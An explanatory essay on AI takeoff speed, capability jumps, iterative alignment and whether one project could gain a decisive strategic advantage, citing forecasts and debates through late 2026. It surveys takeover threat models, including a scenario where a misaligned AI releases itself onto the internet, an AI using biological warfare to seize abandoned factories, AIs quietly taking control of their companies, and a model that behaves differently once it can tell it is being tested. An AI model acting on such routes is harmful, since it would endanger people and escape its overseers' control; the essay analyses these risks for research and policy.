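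The arrival date also matters apart from its effect on duration. According to Forethought, extra years would give safety researchers more people, money and knowledge, and would give governments time to learn to use AI. But each extra year before superintelligence could also bring a risk of great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Today's methods might also be unusually safe, because AI trained on human writing learns a great deal about human values. A later method might lack that advantage. Even so, Forethought thinks people are more likely to avoid an AI takeover if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes by the end of 2027.

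Early arrival also conflicts with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo gave the example of human-level AI arriving in 2030. On Christiano's view, the world economy should then double during 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028. That earlier doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy is growing in 2026. Kokotajlo mostly concluded from this conflict that takeoff would be fast, while Christiano mostly concluded that AGI was further away.

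The conflict is less serious if "slow" refers to capabilities, which could improve steadily for several years before world output responds. The argument for an early start depends only on safety researchers having those years to experiment, but by late 2026 many forecasters no longer expected several years of steady improvement either.

### The argument in 2026

Developers have far more computing power than they had when Altman wrote his essay, and they are adding to it quickly. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies' capital spending will be up 77% on the year before, though not all of that money goes into AI. According to Huxiu, Altman said in the August interview that building computing capacity was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history.

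These figures support part of his old argument. Suppose that spending had grown by 77% every year and that all the equipment still worked. If companies then stopped improving AI for a year but kept buying equipment at the 2026 rate, their stock would grow by about 43%, or by 77% if spending kept rising as before. A pause in improving AI that let companies keep buying equipment would therefore create a large overhang.

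The boom also undermines the claim that going early keeps the overhang small. One commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* asked why anyone worried about too much computing power would raise money to make more chips. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but a company that serves customers with a million chips can switch many of them to AI research as soon as AI can do that research well. Parrack (2026), discussing national advantage in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. The more chips there are when AI research becomes automatic, the faster the takeoff is likely to be, even if those chips were already in use.

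The claim about coordination looks weaker than it did in 2023, because Chinese developers are now close behind and an agreement among a few Western companies would no longer be enough. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026), Lifland wrote that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

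Waiting could make coordination even harder, as Altman's side would predict. Forethought thinks the United States will very likely lead if AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027. It sees a substantial chance that China leads if this happens by 2035, and about even odds if it happens by 2045. The current leaders also show signs of taking the danger seriously. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman now wants limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

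The forecasts of November 2026 are the hardest evidence to fit with Altman's preferred combination. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

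By 10 November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If both came in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

Christiano has moved in the same direction. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth". Christiano also worries that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be very harmful, because thieves could take the system or the methods for building it while a developer paused to make it safe. That risk makes the extra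 months of a slow takeoff less certain to be useful than the 2023 argument assumed.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that AI researcher Ege Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, the 2023 case can't be judged yet, because the early date it assumes would still be 14 years away. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will arrive early, but with little sign of the slow takeoff that was supposed to make an early date safe.

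### Early AGI and a late transformation

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about when very capable AI will arrive. Many other people now expect AGI within a few years, or think it is already here, but still expect the world to change slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who don't worry about AI causing human extinction hold this view. Their short timelines make them sound close to the people who do worry, but they expect a very long takeoff or none.

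Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If, in mid-2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the speed of takeoff is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that each calendar year would then bring.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. In what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate factories and chip production before it can improve that quickly, so the change takes years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

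Three forecasts could all have AI scientists arriving in 2028 and differ only in what happens afterwards. To use invented rates, a hundred years of progress at the old pace would take one year if progress became a hundred times as fast, and ten years if it became ten times as fast. If it became only one and a half times as fast, the same progress would take about 67 years, until 2095.

Differing definitions of AGI complicate this. Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines often define AGI more mildly, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. Someone might say that AGI arrived in 2026 and will transform the world by 2060, a takeoff of 34 years. If the same person thinks AI will do all scientific work only in 2050, the takeoff from that milestone lasts ten years. Their disagreement with someone who expects AI scientists in 2028 is then partly about when those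 systems will arrive. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now sees AGI as a continuous process and no longer expects a single breakthrough, which also makes the start of the transition harder to date.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", though most people's lives had changed little so far. According to Huxiu, he told an interviewer in August 2026 that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. He now thought that companies and people change more slowly than he had expected. Even he still copied and pasted from emails and kept to-do lists by hand, although he could use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help.

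Slow adoption is only one reason for a gap between AGI and its effects. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and so cannot automate most white-collar jobs. If that is the main obstacle, the effects could come quickly once developers give models those abilities, but better models may not help much if the obstacle is the habits of firms and their staff.

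How long people expect the gap to last affects whether they think AI should be slowed down. Cotra would welcome an extra year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200. Someone who expects ordinary growth after AGI has little reason to want that extra time. But slow adoption in the wider economy does not guarantee a slow takeoff in AI research, because a developer can use its own systems without waiting for customers to change their habits. Less than three months after Altman's remarks about how slowly people change, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old speed.

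## Whether capabilities jump

A company can double its pace of progress without any single model being a jump in capabilities. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of past progress. Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 50 points higher than the previous one. That gain equals five years of past progress. If the previous model came out a year earlier, one of those five years was expected, so the new model is four years ahead of trend.

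METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a faster trend, estimating that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary, gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's capability index. After a year at that rate, Anthropic would be 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

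Grace's colleagues have used the measure to look for jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends and finds ten events that clearly moved a trend more than a century ahead. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' progress in the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. But ten years is a high threshold for AI. Four years separate the first version of ChatGPT from the models of late 2026, and a jump equal to those four years of progress would be too small for the AI Impacts list.

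### How the measure and the trend change the answer

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they released more energy per dollar. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, but the researchers doubt that it changed the cost much.

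Estimates of AI capability can depend heavily on how it is measured. METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's records was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the figure from Google's records was about 9 minutes.

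Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, while staff also give AI vague jobs with no single right answer. Naam adds that the tasks in OpenAI's records lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks suggested. A model could therefore be years ahead of trend on a benchmark but only slightly more useful at work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

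The size of a jump also depends on which trend people fit to the earlier data. Suppose an index reads 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years and 160 in the fourth. If the trend is one doubling a year, the index made two years of progress in the fourth year and is one year ahead of the trend. If the trend is a straight line, the index had been gaining 15 points a year, so its 120-point rise is eight years of progress and puts it seven years ahead.

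The British steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate rises as ships get bigger. Royal Navy battleships made several jumps of ten years or more relative to an exponential trend and none relative to a hyperbolic one.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, vary in a similar way. Progress on the company's index sped up about 1.9-fold if the new trend starts with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it starts with Opus 4.6. Grace's measure makes the jump look smaller than either figure does. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead. METR's later estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the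 method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of trend to the researchers' judgement. They generally wait for two jumps in a row before accepting that a faster trend has begun. A third large gain then counts as normal progress, even if it changes the world as much as the first two.

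Whether capabilities jump, in the sense used here, has little to do with mathematical continuity, which means that a curve has no breaks. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a hard takeoff can follow a continuous curve. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in one afternoon would still pass through every level in between. The scores of released models, by contrast, form a staircase with a break at each release, even when every model is exactly on trend.

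### Duration and continuity

A takeoff can be smooth or jumpy whether it lasts weeks or decades.

| | Takeoff lasts weeks | Takeoff lasts decades |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | AI improves its own software many times a day, a little at a time, and speeds up along a predictable curve | Each year's models are slightly better than the last for thirty years |
| Jumpy | One new training method takes AI from human level to superintelligence in a fortnight | AI barely improves for ten years at a time, and three breakthroughs supply most of the progress |

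The smooth takeoff that lasts weeks is probably the hardest of the four to picture. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the twentieth would take about ten hours. If human-level AI came with the tenth doubling and superintelligence with the twentieth, the takeoff would last less than five weeks, and the timing of every doubling would fit the pattern of the earlier ones exactly.

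A forecaster who had assumed one doubling a year would see the same five weeks as a jump of about ten years' progress. The takeoff looks smooth only to people who have already noticed that the doublings are getting shorter.

Real AI development may not be able to speed up that much. Forethought discusses two obstacles in a paper on whether automated AI research would cause an explosion in software progress. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. Forethought argues that better algorithms could shorten both experiments and training, so AI might become dramatically more advanced within months without new chips. That makes a smooth takeoff over months plausible, but a takeoff over weeks would require training to become very fast.

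Altitude records show that a long process can include sudden jumps. Over the 174 years from 1783 to 1957, the greatest height reached by a man-made object made six jumps, each equal to more than ten years of past progress. Early balloons made two of them, each equal to over a thousand years. The later ones came from a long-range German gun, two V-2 rockets and pellets fired into space. AI could similarly advance through a few great insights decades apart, although the heavy spending of 2026 makes long quiet periods less likely for now.

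Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a world in which AI improves gradually until it is slightly below human level, then crosses some threshold and improves very suddenly. The page quotes Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that people would encounter high-level AI before weaker AI that could already decide conflicts between states. If he is right, a sudden takeoff would come after years of obvious change. Predictions of gradual progress before the threshold and a sudden rise after it could then both be correct.

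### Step size and time to respond

Iterative alignment depends on the size of the steps in capability and the time between them. Small steps let fixes carry over from one generation of models to the next, but researchers also need enough time to make the fixes.

Suppose researchers need six months to fix a fault, and a fix still works on a model up to 20 points better than the one they studied.

| Average progress | New generation | Step | Enough time to fix faults? | Do fixes work on the next generation? |
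|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | Every year | 12 points | Yes | Yes |
| 12 points a year | Every five years | 60 points | Yes | No |
| 120 points a year | Every month | 10 points | No | Yes |
| 120 points a year | Every year | 120 points | Yes | No |

If AI improves by 120 points a year, a developer can't have both small steps and long gaps between generations. A fix takes six months, so if the developer trains a model every month, AI improves by 60 points before the first fix is ready. If it waits a year, the next model is too different for the fix to work. With these figures, iterative alignment is possible only below 40 points a year, because faster progress moves AI more than 20 points in six months.

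Slow progress isn't enough for alignment, because the size of the step from one generation to the next also matters. In the second row, researchers have five years to study each generation, but the next is 60 points better and their fixes no longer work. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, because its method subtracts the years that have passed, and 60 points in five years is exactly on trend.

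Behaviour can also change a lot between models whose scores on an index differ only slightly. The Issawiki page on soft-hard takeoff expresses doubt that safety methods developed on earlier systems would work on a general AI, which might be a different kind of system or simply harder to align. For example, a model might score only two points higher than the last one but be the first that can tell when it is being tested. Earlier test results would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves outside tests.

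Calendar time has a similar weakness as a measure, because people can do more in a month if AI helps them. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a forum post that grew out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme, proposes measuring takeoff by the amount of useful alignment work that people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. In one example, researchers build human-level AI by simulating people, and the simulations keep human values. They could do so much work that a transition of a few days might still be under full control. In a more modest example, automation makes every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, so a five-week takeoff would allow nearly ten years' worth of work.

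A commenter objected that nobody knows how much work alignment needs or how effective researchers will be, so the measure would be hard to use. The measure also assumes that more effort can speed up all work. Even with a hundred times the effort, researchers would need six months to see how a model behaves over six months of use, and legislatures would still take as long to pass a law. AI would also do most of the extra work, so people would have to trust the systems doing it before they had finished making them safe.

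### Jumps that outsiders see

Developers train and use models that they haven't released, so progress that is smooth inside a laboratory can look jumpy to the public. Suppose that a developer's best model improves by 10 points every quarter. If the developer releases every model, the public sees steps of 10 points. If it withholds its models for a year and then releases the latest, the public sees a single step of 40 points. Conversely, a developer that makes a 50-point breakthrough could release a series of weakened versions, so that the public sees five steps of 10 points.

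Outsiders can therefore mistake an acceleration for a jump. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that AI took one step up at Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. The results for Anthropic's internal models show continuing acceleration, which rules that out. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the public and run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power. If that is roughly right, outsiders would underestimate what a laboratory can do with AI even if it released every model immediately.

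One argument against withholding models is that these hidden gains add risk. If a laboratory withholds several generations, everyone outside it loses the benefits of gradual release and has to deal with all the changes at once. A government might also not learn about a dangerous capability until a laboratory has been using it for months.

But the developer's own safety researchers can still study every generation, so withholding models from the public need not make the steps between models larger for them. It does weaken the part of iterative alignment that depends on outsiders, who may notice faults that the developer's staff miss. Releasing a model can also do harm, by helping criminals or showing rivals what is possible. And if the main danger comes from AI that speeds up research inside a laboratory, giving customers access to the same AI won't remove that danger.

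The argument better supports sharing information, which a developer can do without releasing a model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that evidence about how much Mythos speeds up AI research was extremely limited, and that companies should do more to provide it. Anthropic later let METR investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Telling the public more would make surprises less likely, but some of the same details might help competitors catch up.

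Google DeepMind's progress in 2026 also looked different from inside and outside the company. Its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI was taking over parts of the work. That month, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. A jump can therefore come from a burst of spending as well as from a new idea or an overhang.

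In August, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote that DeepMind's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Weeks later, DeepMind's Argon model scored 53 on an index that combines many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 23 points above Google's last comparable model, which was more than seven months old. But it was only 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, so the public had already seen nearly half of the gain.

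Argon was also not a jump for the world as a whole. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a similar index, just behind the two leading models. It could be a jump for Google because Google had fallen behind. Whether a jump leaves one project far ahead depends on how capable its rivals are at the time.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave AI more credit than the October report had seemed to. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes done mostly by AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

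Kavukcuoglu's remark and the steady index may both be accurate. Suppose research had become harder, so that DeepMind's staff would have gained only 7 points a year alone, instead of 10. If AI supplied the other 3, the index would keep rising at its old rate even though AI was a major factor. Kavukcuoglu also spoke nearly two months after the report appeared, by which time Google had released more models. If those models return to the old trend, extra computing power will look like a good explanation for Argon's score. If they pull further ahead, self-improvement becomes more likely, although rising spending on computing could produce the same curve.

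## How many projects are at the front

Google's October model only brought the company level with its rivals, but the same gain would have put it far ahead of weaker ones. In a unipolar world, one project is far ahead of the rest, which could mean anything from having a better product to being able to take control of the world. Writers on AI risk usually mean the latter, and ask whether the leading project is that far ahead, which they call having a decisive strategic advantage.

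A project with this advantage might not use it. If it did, it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to create one. A reader of the guide suggested that a government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse the gamble, but an AI indifferent to risk might take it.

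Even with hindsight, people disagree about whether an advantage was decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. One reader of Grace's guide thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replacing the bombs it used before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe.

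A project or an AI could also do enormous harm with an advantage too small to let it rule the world. An AI could, for example, destroy both humanity and itself. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, which several AIs could have at once.

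### During the transition and after it

The number of projects competing during the transition may differ from the number of powers left afterwards.

| | One power afterwards | Several powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One project during the transition | The project's AI takes control of the world | The project licenses its AI to many governments and companies, which use it for their own ends |
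| Several projects during the transition | One of several close rivals gains a decisive advantage in the last few months | Rival AIs, or states that rely on them, keep each other in check |

The top right case is easy to overlook. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without that AI having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. She adds that most technologies have spread this way.

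The number of powers can also change after the transition. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways a world with several superintelligences could later come under one authority. One superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage from a second leap in technology, or all of them might unite by treaty.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which counting the leading projects at the start of 2027 would give little idea of how many powers there would be two years later. At the start, three American companies are within a month of each other and a Chinese company is more than six months behind. By the end of the year, two of the American companies have merged, and the president has made the third sell them most of its computing power. A misaligned AI has also released itself on the internet, and more than a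 dozen countries are running it. The rival AIs then make a deal to divide up the universe and design a single new AI to enforce it.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that much writing about the economy after AGI takes for granted that several powers will remain. Under a singleton, wealth and ownership would mean little, because people would keep their property only as long as the singleton let them.

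### Whether gradual progress rules out a single winner

The same lead in calendar time gives a project a larger advantage in capability when progress is fast. A project two months ahead has an AI four times as capable as its rival's if ability doubles every month, but only about 12% more capable if ability doubles every year. Bostrom found that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Many people have concluded that a single project could win a fast takeoff but that a gradual one would leave several close together.

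Christiano defended this view in a guest section of Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread, because inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them. A small group with better technology will also do less research than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, which is still a modest share of world output. A company that spends $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies now do, would need only a hundredfold increase to match that.

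Another reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it become that powerful.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress would be gradual but argued that one project might win anyway. He started from Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated all the countries of 1910 together.

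If a 30-year lead was once enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a 3-year lead might be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years (less than four months) when it is a hundred times as fast. Technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at over 30%, even if takeoff was gradual.

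He also answered the objection that no project can discover more than the rest of the world combined. The leading project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, so to stay ahead it only needs more secret discoveries than any other single project. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI progress, because people and their institutions would work much as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project that built the first American atomic bomb, yet it needed four more years to build its own.

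In Kokotajlo's main example, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months halfway through. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. At his original 10 to 100 times, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, so the comparison holds only for speeds of 30 times or more.

Critics also questioned the history. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because industry could not have supplied it. Another pointed out that Kokotajlo had taken his 30-year figure from great powers that were already a large part of the world. An AI project with a hundred-thousandth of world income would have to double in size about sixteen times to reach half. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's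 wealth and people, and ruled it within three years. Cortés had help from disease and local rebels, but an AI might find human allies too.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake that his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time.

He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, the leading project's advantage in secret ideas would keep growing while its lead in time stayed the same.

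Real projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo considered a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries and makes only 10% itself. The second project can use the same public discoveries. The technological gap between the two still grows a little, but the second project reaches any given level of technology much sooner after the leader does.

Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ideas the rival lacks. The rival needs three years to catch up. If public research makes progress ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

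| Pace of progress | Time the rival needs to match 300 secret ideas | Lead needed to take over the world, on Kokotajlo's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times as fast | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 100 times as fast | 0.03 years (11 days) | 0.3 years |

In every row, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs, so faster progress has brought it no closer to a decisive advantage. This is because the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas to take over the world and has 300, however fast progress is.

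But if every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would stay three years ahead, as in the example of the cars. That lead would become decisive once progress was ten times as fast. So whether a gradual takeoff produces a single winner depends heavily on how much of the progress is public.

Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread across many projects has a strong built-in tendency to prevent a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in past periods of rapid growth, because spying would not speed up as much as technology. He also thought that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain one.

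In 2026 a good deal of progress comes from inside the companies. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI, which speeds up Anthropic without directly speeding up its rivals. But its rivals have AI of their own, so Anthropic's lead in time might stay about the same instead of growing.

### Nations, companies and the AIs themselves

According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily. He doubted that a company could do the same, because a company that refused to sell its technology would earn less than its competitors and have less to spend on research. It would also need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and at that size it would look more like a coalition of states.

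Kokotajlo replied that small groups often take control of large ones. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, along with some underhand methods, rather than by fighting it. Usually, the company's own AIs would already have taken control of the company. He also suggested that a government could tax a booming AI industry and spend the money on one secret project, whose budget would then grow along with the industry.

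Companies can also earn money without revealing how their technology works. AI developers already do this by letting customers use a model over the internet while keeping the model itself and most of their methods private. Christiano's argument from lost revenue is therefore weaker for AI than for a machine that competitors can buy and take apart.

An AI might not need to be ahead in everything to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a fairly small edge in one crucial skill could be enough if attacking is easier than defending, since defenders have to stop every attack. In his example, an AI with only moderate skill in logistics and production is good enough at biological warfare to overcome human defences, so it could cripple society and then take over the abandoned factories.

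If the AI relied on power stations that people run, destroying society would destroy the AI too, unless it could run the stations itself. A commenter noted that this protection will weaken as more infrastructure is automated. According to Sotala, the skill an AI needs to take over also depends on its goals, because an AI that cares about people now alive would have to find a less destructive way to do it.

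People might also hand over power voluntarily. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes AIs making up a growing share of the economy, which gives people more reason to develop them and to turn over control. No AI would have to seize power at any particular moment. Many AIs could come to dominate people this way without any one AI dominating the others, so preventing a single winner would not by itself keep people in charge.

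### Why takeoff time can drop out

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first powerful AI could disable its rivals. They assume that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and that the second AI prepares a defence. The first AI wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare its defence.

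For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence will be ready 35 days after the first AI starts preparing its attack, which is too late. If the second AI is only 5 days behind, its defence will be ready after 25 days, and both AIs will survive.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model, because both AIs go through a takeoff of the same length before they can attack or defend, and a longer one delays both equally. The result would change if the lengths differed. If the second AI took 10% longer than the first, a one-month takeoff would add three days to its lag and a ten-year one would add a year. But over ten years the second project would also have more time to copy the leader, which could cancel out the added lag.

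More competitors generally make a single winner less likely. When there are more projects, the gaps between them tend to be smaller, and an attacker has to beat every rival's defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI that isn't sure it is first has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

### Whether more firms make the race riskier

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the number of firms competing to build AGI. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They assume firms see enormous value in being first, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. A catastrophe would harm every firm, whichever one caused it.

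When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share of them on speed. To see why, consider a simplified contest in which an industry has 100 units of resources, each firm starts by spending half of its resources on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed.

| Firms | Resources per firm | Each firm's chance of winning | Increase in that chance from moving one unit from safety to speed |
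|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | None |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 1.8 percentage points |

A firm with no competitors would want speed only to get AGI sooner. With ten firms, each gains more by shifting resources from safety to speed, and its own safety work matters only in the one case in ten in which it wins. If another firm wins, the danger depends on that firm's safety work.

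Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to benefit from building AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though the risk of catastrophe makes building AGI worse, on average, than not building it. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris, a firm that dropped out would suffer from any catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms rush for a decisive strategic advantage even though they expect to end up worse off.

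In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources reduce the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but increase that chance if there are more. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers. A regulator can't learn from the model whether five companies is too many, since that depends on the size of the prize and how dangerous AGI is.

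The idea that competition can weaken safety is older than AGI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls underinvestment in safety by competing firms a familiar mechanism, and cites work from 2016 showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. Newer models disagree more about when competition is harmful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, especially when their systems are similar, but can also make them hold back too long because each would rather let a rival try the technology first.

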